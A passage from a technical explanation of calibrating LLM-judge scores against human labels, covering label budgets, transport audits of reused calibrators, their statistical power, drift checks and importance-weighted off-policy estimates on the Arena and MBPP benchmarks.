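Landesberg and Narayan apply the rule to Arena, where the ratio of judge cost to label cost is 0.064. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, they estimate that the calibrator accounts for about 90 percent of the variance. The variance ratio is then (0.90 × 50)/(0.10 × 1,000) = 0.45, and the best labelled share is √0.064 × √0.45 ≈ 17 percent. They label 5 percent in their headline configuration. Under the rule, the money spent on 1,000 scores and 50 labels would instead buy about 490 scores and 83 labels, which would lower the variance by a quarter and the standard error by 13 percent.

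An equivalent check without square roots is to compare the calibrator's share of the variance with the labels' share of the spending, since the two are equal at the optimum. In this example, labels account for 44 percent of the spending and the calibrator for 90 percent of the variance, so the study should use more labels.

The authors also advise spreading a fixed number of labels over more prompts. This is compatible with the rule because the advice holds the number of labels constant and does not include the price of the additional scores.

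The figure of 17 percent is probably too low, because it uses the jackknife's estimate of calibration variance, which the coverage results show is an underestimate. The paper's diagnostics allow a correction. With 5 percent of responses labelled and the calibrator treated as fixed, the errors had a standard deviation of 9.0 estimated standard errors. The real variance was thus about 81 times the part due to prompts, which puts the calibrator's share near 99 percent. The variance ratio becomes 80 × 0.05 = 4, and the rule gives a labelled share of about 50 percent. The same calculation at the other label fractions gives 42 to 50 percent. The correction is rough because these errors may include some transport error, but it shows that the rule is sensitive to the calibrator's share. Raising that share from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the variance ratio by eleven.

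When one calibrator serves P policies, every prompt needs P judge scores but no extra labels. Scoring therefore costs more relative to labelling, and the optimal share of prompts to label grows by a factor of √P. With five policies and the paper's variance ratio, that share rises from 17 to 38 percent.

The rule minimises the variance of the estimate of a policy's level. Ranking policies can take fewer labels, because part of the calibrator's error is common to all the policies and cancels when they are compared. The authors defend their choice of 5 percent by its cost and ranking accuracy, not as the best allocation for estimating levels.

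### What the fourteenfold saving compares

Landesberg and Narayan's headline result is 99 percent pairwise accuracy at one fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. They obtained it at their largest sample size, with 5 percent of the base policy's responses labelled. The costs below follow from their prices for 5,000 prompts.

| | Label every response | Label 5% of base, score everything | Ratio |
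|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | $11.00 | $0.55 + $0.70 = $1.25 | 8.8 |
| Five policies, one calibrator | $55.00 | $0.55 + $3.50 = $4.05 | 13.6 |

The 98.7 percent accuracy at the largest sample size is a favourable case. Averaged over all sample sizes and label fractions, two-stage calibration orders 94 percent of pairs correctly. At the largest sample size, every run also uses essentially the same prompts, responses and judge scores, and only the choice of labelled responses varies. An accuracy of 98.7 percent means six or seven errors on 500 pairs across the 50 runs. Even if all of those errors were on base and its copy, the method would have put these two identical policies in the "right" order in about 87 percent of runs, because it was reproducing a chance difference in one fixed set of responses. New responses from the same five policies would be a harder test.

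The cost comparison has a different weakness. It compares the calibrated method with labelling all 5,000 responses of one policy, which estimates that policy's mean far more precisely. With the spread of labels in Sood's sample, the standard error would be about 0.003 with full labelling and 0.013 with 250 labels and a judge. A fair comparison would use the cost of matching the calibrated method's precision without the judge.

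The variance formula at the start of this section answers that for a policy with its own labels. A plain average of m labels has variance σ²/m. If scores are plentiful, calibration reduces this to about (1 − R²)σ²/m, so each label does the work of

1/(1 − R²)

labels. Neither Landesberg and Narayan nor the *CJE* documentation reports this calculation for Arena, but it follows from published figures. A correlation of about 0.4 between judge and oracle, as in Sood's sample, gives R² ≈ 0.16 and a gain of about 1.2. A curved calibrator or a length covariate may explain a little more. The gain would be 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6 and 2.8 at 0.8.

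On Arena, 250 labels with 5,000 judge scores give about the same precision as 295 labels alone. The scores cost $0.70 and replace 45 labels that cost $0.10 in total, so for one policy at these prices, the shop would do better to buy more labels instead of judge scores. With specialists who charge $2 per grade, the same scores would save $90, or about 15 percent of the labelling bill.

From his simulations, Arawjo similarly recommends using a judge only when its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and considers one below 0.2 too poor to use. The judge in Sood's sample, at about 0.15, would fall below the lower limit.

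Most of the saving comes from reusing one calibrator. To reach the same precision for five policies separately, the shop would need 5 × 295 = 1,475 labels. With a shared calibrator it needs 250, a reduction by a factor of 5.9. A factor of five comes from not labeling the other four policies, and a factor of 1.2 comes from the judge's information about individual responses. Leaving the four policies unlabeled is sound only if the calibrator's average error on their responses is zero.

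Checking this also requires labels, which the $4.05 doesn't include. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy for the check and put the extra cost at 10 to 20 percent initially. Checking four policies would add $0.44 (11 percent) with 50 labels each, or $1.76 (43 percent) with 200 each. Where labels dominate the budget, the total rises from 250 labels to between 450 and 1,050, and the saving relative to 1,475 labels falls from a factor of 5.9 to between 3.3 and 1.4. The saving grows again if the shop can rely on one round of checks for several later evaluations.

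### Comparing two policies on shared prompts

To decide between two policies, the shop should compute an interval for their difference. If both policies answered the same prompts, it can subtract one calibrated reward from the other for each prompt and average the results. With standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation ρ between the two policies' rewards on the same prompt, the variance of the average difference, for a fixed calibrator, is

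(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)/n.

Hard prompts tend to lower both rewards, which makes ρ positive and the variance smaller than it would be for two separate sets of prompts. Arawjo recommends intervals on paired differences for the same reason.

In the *CJE* documentation's synthetic example with 20 shared prompts, the two policies' judge scores have standard deviations of 0.100 and 0.076, but the prompt-by-prompt differences have a standard deviation of only 0.028. Treating the raw scores as two independent samples would give the difference in mean scores a standard error of 0.028. Pairing the scores by prompt reduces it to 0.006.

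After calibration, the estimated difference is +0.038, with a 95 percent interval from −0.027 to +0.102 and a p-value of 0.22. The standard error is now about 0.03, so most of the uncertainty comes from a calibrator fitted to ten labels. More prompts without labels would help little. Pairing still gives a narrower interval, ±0.065 rather than the ±0.107 from combining the two policies' separate intervals as if they were independent. The shop would need nearly three times as much data to narrow the unpaired interval to ±0.065.

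A paired difference can be clearly above zero even when the two separate intervals overlap, as they do here. In this example the paired interval also includes zero, and the software reports no reliable winner, but the policies may still differ. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which here is about 0.08, twice the estimated gap. Detecting a true difference of 0.038 would take about five times as many prompts and labels.

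Pairing does not remove the risk of borrowed calibration, because an error that affects only the candidate's writing style remains in the estimated difference between the two policies, no matter how many prompts they share.

Comparing many policies also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Five policies form ten pairs. If all five were equally good and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false difference at the 5 percent level would be about 40 percent. The p-values in the *CJE* summary are not adjusted for multiple comparisons. When there are more than five policies, Landesberg and Narayan advise controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of declared differences that are false. Arawjo's software automatically widens the pairwise intervals so that the stated confidence level applies to all of them together.

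## Checking whether the calibration holds for a new policy

The confidence intervals in the previous section are valid for a new policy only if transport holds, meaning that the residuals average zero on that policy's responses:

E[Y − f(S)] = 0 under π′.

Checking whether the calibration holds for a new policy requires labels on that policy's own responses. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend a transport audit, a test on a small random sample of those responses, before using a reused calibrator to make an important decision.

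### New styles and new prompts

Transport can fail even when every policy answers the same prompts. Suppose the current assistant's replies earn an average grade of 0.70 at a judge score of 0.80, and 0.75 at 0.85. The candidate writes the same replies but ends each one with a cheerful summary, which raises the judge score from 0.80 to 0.85 without changing the specialists' grades. The calibrator then predicts a grade of 0.75 for these replies, but their average grade is still 0.70, so their mean residual is −0.05.

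Landesberg and Narayan distinguish this failure from distribution shift, in which the prompts change, but distribution shift can also break the condition. Suppose the calibrator is 0.10 too high for questions about returns and 0.10 too low for questions about warranties. If half of December's messages concern returns and half concern warranties, the errors cancel. If 80 percent of March's messages concern warranties and the rest concern returns, the mean residual becomes 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10 = +0.06, even though the assistant has not changed.

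The shop can correct the failure on the March messages with its old labels, by reweighting them to match the new mix of messages or adding the topic as a covariate. The old labels contain nothing about the cheerful summaries, so only new grades can reveal the failure there.

The graders can change too. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* examines evaluations in which the human raters, the system outputs or both differ from those at deployment. An audit by the shop's usual specialists would not reveal whether customers judge the replies by different standards, because it compares the calibrator only with the specialists' grades.

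### Stronger conditions that imply transport

Several stricter assumptions would guarantee transport without an audit.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Mean sufficiency | At a given score, neither the prompt nor the text of the response changes the expected label: E[Y \| X, A, S] = μ(S) |
| Prentice-style surrogacy | At a given score and prompt, knowing the policy gives no further information about the label |
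| Equal calibration curves | At every score, both policies' responses have the same average label |
| Transport | The residuals average zero over all of the candidate's responses |

Mean sufficiency is a very strong condition because it requires every reply scored 0.85 to have the same expected grade, whatever the reply says. It implies equal curves, and equal curves imply transport if f matches the logging policy's curve. Prentice-style surrogacy implies transport only if the calibrator uses the same information as the surrogacy condition. If the condition holds given the score *and* the prompt, a calibrator based on the score alone can still fail, because the new policy may earn a score of 0.85 on different prompts from the logging policy.

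Transport is weaker because errors may cancel, as they did for December's questions about returns and warranties. A passed audit therefore applies only to the mix of prompts and responses that the analyst sampled, and it may not hold if that mix changes.

Landesberg and Narayan compare their audit with negative controls in epidemiology. Epidemiologists check an outcome that the treatment cannot affect, and an apparent effect on it reveals a hidden bias. The audit is more direct because its residuals measure the error of interest.

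### The audit step by step

1. Fit the calibrator to the logging policy's labels and freeze it.
2. Draw a random sample of m responses from the candidate. Have the usual graders label them under the usual instructions, preferably without knowing which policy wrote them.
3. Compute the residual Y − f(S) for each response. None of these labels may have contributed to the fit.
4. Calculate the mean residual, its standard deviation s and the statistic t = mean / (s/√m). A one-sample t-test compares this with the values expected if the true mean were zero.
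5. When auditing several policies, correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by that number.
6. If the test does not reject zero, reuse the calibrator. If it does, either fit a new calibrator to the candidate's labels or decline to state a level from the calibrated scores.

Landesberg and Narayan also ask for the estimated error and its direction whenever a policy fails. They suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy.

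Suppose the specialists grade 50 of the candidate's replies, and the residuals average −0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.028, t is −2.12 and the p-value is about 0.04, so the candidate fails at the usual 5 percent threshold. If the shop had audited four candidates together, the Bonferroni threshold would be 1.25 percent and the candidate would pass with the same residuals.

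The correction makes the threshold stricter, which reduces false discoveries, the main concern in most research. But it also makes a shop more likely to reuse a biased calibrator, which is usually the worse error in an audit. The shop should therefore look at the estimate of −0.06 and its interval, from about −0.12 to 0.00, as well as the verdict.

A mean residual combines a real difference between the policies with the error from fitting f to a limited number of labels. The shop can treat f as fixed if it only wants to know whether this particular f is biased for the candidate. To find out whether the candidate's style caused the bias, it also needs to account for the fitting error. Landesberg and Narayan do this by refitting the calibrator without each fold in turn and recomputing the residuals. With 100 labels used to fit the calibrator, 50 in the audit and a spread of 0.20 in both, including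 the fitting error would raise the standard error from 0.028 to about 0.035.

### The audit on Arena

On their Arena benchmark, Landesberg and Narayan tested the calibrator from the base policy on the other four policies, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125. The clone, the larger premium model and the policy with the parallel-universe prompt passed. The unhelpful policy failed, with a mean residual of −0.31 and a p-value below 0.001.

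The clone was almost certain to pass because it repeats the base policy, so the passes by premium and parallel universe are more informative. The typical error of 0.022 in the estimated levels, measured against complete labels, is further evidence that no large bias went unnoticed in these policies.

The failure of the unhelpful policy was easy to detect. With a residual spread of 0.20, ten labels would give a standard error of 0.063, and the bias of −0.31 is almost five times that in magnitude. The benchmark shows that the audit can expose a policy instructed to mislead users, but the benchmark has no policy with a moderate bias, such as 0.05, which would be more realistic and harder to detect.

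The test used a label fraction of 25 percent. If that fraction applied to each audited policy, the audit had 250 labels per policy at 1,000 prompts and about 1,240 at the full sample size. Both exceed the paper's recommended 50 to 200 labels, so a typical user's audit would be less sensitive. The *CJE* documentation includes a smaller example with 50 labels per policy that were not used in the fit, and the unhelpful policy fails there too.

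Landesberg and Narayan argue that the ranking still holds despite this failure because the unhelpful policy's corrected value, about 0.48, is far below the others' 0.75. But 0.48 looks like the *uncorrected* estimate. If it already included the correction of −0.31, the calibrated estimate would have been 0.79 and the worst policy would have ranked near the top, contrary to the high ranking accuracy they report. In Sood's small sample, the unhelpful policy's labels were 0.645 below the base policy's, which puts its true value closer to 0.1. The unhelpful policy ranks last with either value.

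### The audit on programming tasks

The MBPP experiment described earlier tests the audit on objective labels, since the oracle label is whether code passes its unit tests. Landesberg and Narayan fitted the calibrator to GPT-4o's answers under a standard prompt, then audited it for four other policies on 257 problems. The third column of the table is calculated from the published pass rates.

| Policy | Pass rate | Difference from the logging policy's 87.4% | Audit result |
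|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with an expert prompt | 87.2% | −0.002 | passed |
| GPT-4o with a minimal prompt | 87.4% | 0.000 | passed |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | failed: −0.065, p = 0.006 |
| deliberately buggy code | 56.0% | −0.314 | failed: −0.280, p < 0.001 |

The paper attributes GPT-4o mini's failure to the judge scoring code from its own model. It advises against using a model to judge its own outputs without an audit.

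The table suggests that the judge may have been unable to tell weaker code from stronger, rather than having favoured its own. If its scores contained no information, calibration would assign the logging policy's average, 0.874, to every response, and each policy's mean residual would equal the difference between its pass rate and 0.874. For GPT-4o mini, the mean residual and this difference agree to three decimal places. A second judge from an unrelated model could help to separate the two explanations.

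The buggy policy's results also indicate a weak judge. Its calibrated rewards averaged 0.840, which is 0.280 above its true pass rate of 0.560. That average was only 0.034 below the logging policy's mean, while the true pass rate was 0.314 lower. The paper's explanation is a shortage of labels at low scores. 31 percent of the buggy answers scored below the logging policy's tenth percentile, where there was only a tenth of the calibration data. The paper also reports a Youden's J of 0.05 for the judge on code correctness. This index measures how well yes-or-no judgements separate correct from incorrect code, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

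When the judge is this weak, the transport audit in effect tests whether the candidate's average equals the logging policy's. The two policies that passed the audit are the two with almost the same pass rate as the logging policy. The error reductions reported earlier, which range from 18 percent with 49 labels to 84 percent with all 974, cover only these two policies, so they describe calibration only where its main assumption had already passed a test.

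### How much a pass is worth

A test can pass because the bias is zero or because the sample is too small to reveal it. For a single policy at the 5 percent level, an audit has an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias of

(1.96 + 0.84) × s/√m = 2.8 × s/√m.

The table uses a normal approximation with a spread of s = 0.20. That spread is realistic for judges like the one on Arena, where the best linear rescaling of the scores left a typical error of about 0.21 in Sood's sample.

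| Labels in the audit | Bias detectable with 80% power | The same, with a correction for four policies | Chance of detecting a bias of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.079 | 0.094 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.067 | 17% |
| 200 | 0.040 | 0.047 | 29% |
| 400 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 52% |
| 800 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 81% |

Landesberg and Narayan plan their sample sizes around policy differences of about 0.02. Audits of the sizes they recommend would miss a bias that large between 71 and 89 percent of the time.

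When a new policy passes a small audit, the shop should therefore become only slightly more confident that the policy has no bias. Suppose half of all new policies have no bias and the other half have a bias of 0.05. An audit with 50 labels would pass 95 percent of the unbiased policies and 58 percent of the biased ones. A pass would lower the probability of bias from 50 to 38 percent.

Yes-or-no labels weaken the audit still further because they vary more. For GPT-4o mini on MBPP, a pass rate of 80.9 percent implies a residual standard deviation of about 0.39 if the judge's scores explain little of the variation in the labels. An audit with 50 labels would have detected the calibration bias of −0.065 only 22 percent of the time, and one with 200 labels about 65 percent of the time.

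Enough labels would solve the problem, but they would also remove much of the need for a calibrator. With 800 labels on the candidate's responses and a label standard deviation of 0.23, the plain average of those labels has a standard error of 0.008, so the shop could report that average and ignore the judge. A reused calibrator saves money only if the audit is much smaller than the sample needed to measure the policy directly, and an audit that small can rule out only large errors. It can still help the shop find a badly overrated policy among many, but it cannot support a claim that one policy beats another by 0.02.

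### Pass, fail and inconclusive

The documentation for an earlier release of Landesberg and Narayan's software showed a weekly check with 48 labels, a mean error of +0.007 and an interval from −0.05 to +0.06. The check reported "PASS" and "your calibration is still valid", although the data were compatible with a bias of 0.05 in either direction. The interval implies a residual spread of about 0.19, so the check has the same limited power as the 50-label audit in the table.

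The current *CJE* documentation lists five states for a reused calibrator: pass, fail, inconclusive, not graded and not checked. "Not checked" applies when the user supplies no held-out labels. Users have to request the audit, and the software includes a function for planning its size.

A test against zero has no natural place for an inconclusive result. An analyst can create one by choosing in advance the largest bias that would not matter, M, and comparing it with the confidence interval for the mean residual:

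- pass if the whole interval lies between −M and M
- fail if the whole interval lies above M or below −M
- otherwise inconclusive, in which case the analyst has to collect more labels or leave the question open.

With M = 0.05, the 48-label example is inconclusive because its interval extends to 0.06. The rule also avoids rejecting a calibration over a negligible bias. With thousands of labels, a bias of 0.01 would fail a t-test even if it affected no decision.

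The rule requires more labels than a simple test against zero. If the true bias is zero and the spread is 0.20, an 80 percent chance of passing takes about 170 labels for M = 0.05 and about 1,050 for M = 0.02. The shop can set M to the smallest bias that would change its decision. In the documentation's synthetic example, a calibration shift of 0.038 against the candidate would erase its lead. Excluding a bias of that size would take about 290 labels on the candidate's responses, if production's own residual were known to be zero.

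### Checks on the calibrator and its range

A reliability diagram compares predicted and actual labels across the scale. The analyst groups labelled responses by judge score and plots each group's average label against its average calibrated reward, which must come from out-of-fold predictions. If the calibrator is accurate, the points lie near the diagonal. The diagram can reveal a calibration curve with the wrong shape, such as one that makes rewards too high in the middle and too low at the ends.

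Landesberg and Narayan draw binomial intervals around the points and accept the calibrator if the intervals include the diagonal. Binomial intervals suit yes-or-no labels, but for grades between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.20, they are more than twice as wide as they should be. With 20 labels in a group, a binomial interval extends about 0.19 on each side, so the check would miss an error of 0.10. An interval based on the actual standard deviation would extend about 0.09.

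The out-of-fold error is the typical size of the residuals on the logging policy. If it is no smaller than the spread of the labels, the scores do not help predict the labels of individual responses. The error can also reveal an overfitted first stage in two-stage calibration, but it is a poor detector of bias. If the residuals have a spread of 0.20, shifting them all by 0.08 raises the root-mean-square error only to 0.215. Both checks normally use the logging policy's labels, so a good result does not show that the calibrator suits the candidate policy.

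Checking what share of the candidate's scores fall outside the labelled range requires no new labels. Responses with these scores are assigned rewards without direct evidence. By default, Landesberg and Narayan withhold the estimated level if more than 5 percent of the scores lie outside the range and the calibration curve is also flat at its ends. With labels between 0 and 1, the reward for each out-of-range response can be off by at most 1, so a 5 percent share limits the resulting error in the mean to 0.05.

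The flatness requirement is questionable. A constant reward beyond the labelled range is likely to be further from the truth when f ends steeply, because a steep end suggests that the labels are still rising, while a flat end may mean that they have stopped. Suppose f rises from 0.70 to 0.80 between scores of 0.80 and 0.90, where the labelled range ends. A reply scored 0.98 gets 0.80, but continuing the line would give 0.88. The 5 percent limit is safer without the flatness requirement. The *CJE* documentation describes the refusal simply as a response to scores outside the labelled range.

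When the software does not report a level, the analyst can still report bounds. Suppose 10 percent of a candidate's replies score above the labelled range and the other 90 percent have an average reward of 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 90 percent contribute 0.675 to the mean and the 10 percent contribute between 0 and 0.10, so the value lies between 0.675 and 0.775. If the labels never fall as scores rise and the highest fitted reward is 0.80, the lower bound rises to 0.755. These bounds assume that the calibrator is right within the labelled range. Without a level, a ranking of two policies can be trusted only if their bounds do not overlap.

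The range check also misses regions inside the range that have few labels. A single labelled reply with a score of 0.10 extends the range down to 0.10, even if the next lowest score is 0.60. This matters for the buggy policy on MBPP, because nearly a third of its answers fell in the region that held the lowest tenth of the calibration scores. Counting the labels near each score that the candidate policy often receives would show where labels are sparse.

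### Subgroups, deciles and drift

Averaging the audit residuals within groups may reveal errors that cancel in the overall mean. Landesberg and Narayan suggest using ten equal groups by score, and testing user groups separately when fairness matters.

A test on one group can detect a bias that the overall test misses. Suppose the calibrator scores the shop's Spanish replies 0.15 too high and is right about all others, and a tenth of the replies are in Spanish. The overall bias is 0.015, which an audit with 200 labels would detect about 18 percent of the time. The mean residual for the 20 Spanish replies in that audit has a standard error of 0.045, so a test on them alone would detect the bias about 90 percent of the time.

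This works so well only if the shop names the group in advance. If it tests ten deciles with 20 labels each and applies a Bonferroni correction, the bias in a decile must be about 0.16 for the shop to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A coarse judge scale may not divide into deciles at all. In Sood's Arena sample, 61 percent of the responses share a score of 0.85, so a single value fills six of the ten groups. Two-stage calibration partly avoids this problem because it uses response length to separate tied responses.

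Calibration can also become outdated while the policy stays the same. The provider may update the judge model, or the specialists may become stricter. To monitor the judge, Landesberg and Narayan suggest keeping a fixed set of prompts and responses, called anchors, and rescoring them periodically. They compare the old and new rankings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, and compute a p-value from random permutations.

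A small p-value is evidence only that the anchors' new order is related to the old one. If τ fell from 1 to 0.7 on a hundred anchors, the p-value would still be tiny. Comparing τ with the value from scoring the anchors twice on the same day is more useful. If the judge starts to rate every response 0.05 higher, the order stays the same but every calibrated estimate may be wrong, so the shop should also compare the anchors' average scores.

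Anchor scores can reveal a change among the specialists only if the specialists grade the anchors again. To detect such a change, the paper recommends repeating the transport audit on fresh labels in each period. It also mentions cumulative-sum charts, which add up successive residuals. A small persistent bias accumulates in the sum, so the chart can reveal it sooner than separate tests of each month's labels.

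### After a failed audit

The shop can correct the candidate's estimated level by adding the mean residual from the audit. Most of the remaining uncertainty then comes from the audit. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.20, the audit's standard error is 0.028 with 50 labels and 0.014 with 200.

The shop should apply the correction after every audit, not only after those that fail. Suppose the true bias is 0.03 and each audit has 50 labels. About one audit in five fails, and in those audits the estimated bias averages about 0.07, because an audit fails only when its estimate is large. If the shop corrected only after failures, it would correct these policies by more than twice the right amount on average and leave the rest uncorrected. The correction does add noise, and with 50 labels, a policy whose true bias is below 0.028 would have a smaller typical error without it. But the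 shop does not know which policies those are, and the interval around a corrected estimate does not depend on the transport assumption.

Landesberg and Narayan prefer recalibrating to applying a single correction, because a single correction moves every reward by the same amount. For the unhelpful policy on Arena, subtracting 0.31 from every reward would turn 0.20 into −0.11, which is impossible on the label scale. The corrected rewards could not be used to compare topics or find weak responses, and the correction would become wrong if the mix of responses changed. A calibrator fitted to the candidate policy's own labels can adjust some scores a lot and others not at all.

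Recalibration has only a small advantage for estimating the overall mean, because both methods use the same labels and a new isotonic fit to 50 labels is imprecise. It is more valuable when the shop has a few hundred labels or expects to evaluate the same policy again.

The candidate needs its own calibrator. Suppose the candidate's labels are 0.10 below the logging policy's at every score, and the shop pools 100 labels from each to fit a single curve. If both policies have similar scores, the curve will lie about halfway between them. It will overstate the candidate by 0.05 and understate the logging policy by 0.05, so a comparison of the two will still be off by the full 0.10. The pooled residuals will average zero, so checking their average won't reveal the error.

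If the shop can do neither, it can report the average of the audit labels with its interval and leave out the judge. Landesberg and Narayan call this fallback oracle-only evaluation. When the judge is weak, this average is almost as precise as the corrected estimate.

They allow users to postpone the audit for exploratory work and for comparisons that need only a ranking. This is reasonable when the estimated gap between policies is much larger than any plausible difference in bias. It is risky when the estimates are close, because a bias specific to one policy can reverse the ranking.

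### An order for the checks

The shop can save labels by starting with the checks that need none.

1. Confirm that the judge model and its instructions have not changed, and score the anchors again. If their average or order has moved, rescore all the responses with one fixed judge and refit the calibrator.
2. Inspect the calibrator on the logging policy's labels, using the out-of-fold error and a reliability diagram. If the scores barely predict the labels, plan to label every policy directly.
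3. Score the candidate's responses. Measure the share outside the labelled range, count the labels near its common scores and compare its response lengths with those in the logs. Add labels from poorly covered regions before going further.
4. Choose the largest tolerable bias and calculate how many audit labels it requires. If the number approaches the sample needed to measure the policy directly, take that sample instead.
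5. Draw the audit sample at random, with extra responses from important subgroups if necessary, and weight the results accordingly.
6. Report the mean residual with its interval, then the residuals for the subgroups named in advance.
7. Reuse the calibrator if the interval lies within the tolerance. Otherwise apply the correction, recalibrate or withhold the level, and record the date so that the next audit can start from it.

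## What logged responses alone can support

Direct estimation and the transport audit both need responses from the candidate policy. When the shop cannot run the candidate, for instance because doing so would issue real refunds, it has to work from the log collected under π0, which holds messages, replies, judge scores and a few labels.

The log is enough to estimate π0's value. To estimate a candidate's value from the log, the shop has to reweight the stored replies to resemble the mix the candidate would have written.

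### Importance weights in a two-reply example

Suppose a question about a late parcel has only two possible replies, a stock apology with a reward of 0.5 and a tracking link with a reward of 0.9. The logging policy sends the apology 80 percent of the time and the candidate policy 20 percent, so the policies' true values are 0.58 and 0.82. The importance weight of a logged reply, W = π′(A | X) / π0(A | X), is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the apology and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the link. Multiplying a reply's probability under the logging policy by its weight gives its probability under the candidate. The expected value of the weighted average of logged rewards, (1/n) Σ WᵢRᵢ, is therefore the candidate's true value.

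The weights average 1 in the long run but not in every log. Self-normalised weighting corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

V̂ = Σ WᵢRᵢ / Σ Wᵢ.

The doubly robust estimator adds a model q that predicts the reward of each reply. Suppose q predicts 0.6 for the apology and 0.7 for the link, which are both wrong. The average prediction for the candidate's replies is g(X) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.68, and the weighted residuals from the log correct it:

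V̂ = (1/n) Σ { g(Xᵢ) + Wᵢ [Rᵢ − q(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)] }.

The estimator needs only q or the weights to be right. If q is right, the residuals average zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the weighted residuals average the error that q makes on the candidate's replies, so adding them cancels that error. According to the lecture slides *offline learning talk*, the method originated in statistics, and researchers later applied it to off-policy evaluation.

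A log of ten replies should contain two links on average, but it may contain more or fewer.

| Links in the log | Chance | Plain weighting | Self-normalised | Doubly robust | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 20% | 1.17 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 3.9 |

With three links, plain weighting gives an estimate above 1, which no policy could achieve on this scale. Self-normalised estimates always stay within the range of the logged rewards.

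The last column measures how unevenly the weights are spread:

ESS = (Σ Wᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ².

When the weights average 1, the effective sample size equals n / (1 + the variance of the weights). With two links in the log, the ten replies carry about as much information as three equally weighted ones. The measure does not account for kinds of reply that are missing from the log. In the row with no links, all ten replies are apologies with equal weights, so the effective sample size is ten, the maximum, even though the log contains no example of the reply that the candidate usually sends.

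Reweighting still requires transport. A weighted average of calibrated rewards estimates the candidate's mean calibrated reward, which is off by the candidate's mean residual δ(π′). In principle, the same weights could estimate that residual from the labelled part of the log, since the average of W × (Y − f) under π0 equals δ(π′). The shop could then audit a policy it had never run, but the audit would use at most a few hundred labels and would be no more reliable than the weights.

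### Weights for whole responses

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm of the weight is therefore a sum over tokens:

log W = Σ [log π′(token) − log π0(token)],

where each probability depends on the message and the tokens before it. To compute it, the analyst feeds the stored response to each model and reads off the probability that the model assigns to every token that actually came next. This technique is called teacher forcing. It needs access to the candidate's model, even though the candidate writes nothing. If the provider has withdrawn that model, the shop cannot compute the weights and reweighting is impossible too.

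Landesberg and Narayan report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support teacher forcing for their chat models, and that Fireworks AI was the only hosting service they found with reliable support. They recommend checking that identical requests return identical probabilities, and that the probability of the message and reply together equals the probability of the message times the probability of the reply given the message. Of the 39 prompts they dropped from the Arena benchmark, 11 failed such checks for the base policy and 28 lacked probabilities for another policy.

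### Smoothing the weights along the judge score

Raw weights for long responses vary enormously. On Arena, the premium policy's weights spanned 130 orders of magnitude. Landesberg and Narayan smooth the raw weights as follows.

1. Rescale the raw weights to average 1.
2. Fit isotonic regressions of the weights on the judge score, one increasing and one decreasing. Use the other folds for each fit, as in reward calibration, and rescale the results to average 1.
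3. Add a third option in which every weight is 1.
4. Mix the three options in the proportions that minimise the variance of weight times reward.
5. If the variance of the mixed weights exceeds 1, shrink them towards 1 until it does not.

Smoothing along the score is well motivated because, if the judge score captures everything about a response that matters for its expected label, the analyst needs only the average weight at each score. That average is the candidate's frequency of the score divided by π0's, and all other variation in the weights is noise. The variance limit in the last step also guarantees an effective sample size of at least 50 percent, however much the candidate differs from π0. The paper's minimum for trusting reweighted estimates is 30 percent, so smoothed weights always pass that check when the limit is on.

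### Results on Arena

For the three policies that differ from base, the raw weights had an effective sample size of 0.4 to 0.7 percent, equivalent to 20 to 35 of the nearly 5,000 responses. Even the clone, which is the base policy run again, reached only 26 percent. Smoothing raised the figures to between 82 and 99 percent, and the authors expected this to make the estimates usable.

| Estimator | Typical error in a policy's value | Policy pairs in the right order | Best policy identified |
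|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised, raw weights | 0.160 | 38.3% | 8.7% |
| Calibrated weighting, smoothed | 0.025 | 47.1% | 19.0% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 0.046 | 78.3% | 46.3% |
| Doubly robust, smoothed | 0.022 | 90.9% | 81.0% |
| Doubly robust, smoothed, with length | 0.026 | 94.1% | 87.7% |
| Direct, with length | 0.026 | 94.4% | 89.5% |

Only the methods in the top two rows use logged responses alone. The doubly robust estimators also need a new response from the candidate policy to every prompt, so a team that cannot run the candidate cannot use them. Calibrated weighting ordered pairs of policies slightly less accurately than chance, and it picked the best of five policies about as often as random selection would.

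The raw weights did even worse, possibly in part because of response length. On responses that π0 generated, each token's log ratio is negative on average, so a typical response's weight shrinks as it gets longer. The few responses that dominate the estimate are therefore likely to be short, even if the candidate would usually write longer ones.

### Token probabilities and logger coverage

Landesberg and Narayan give two reasons for the failure and say they cannot cleanly separate the two. One is that the token probabilities are unreliable. The clone shares the base policy's model, prompt and settings, so all its weights should equal 1. They attribute the shortfall mainly to non-determinism in the hosting service and rounding differences in the summed probabilities.

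Small errors in each token's ratio would be enough to reduce the effective sample size to 26 percent. If the errors in log W were roughly normal, an effective sample size that low would imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 per response. If that error were spread independently over 300 tokens, each token's ratio would typically be off by about 7 percent.

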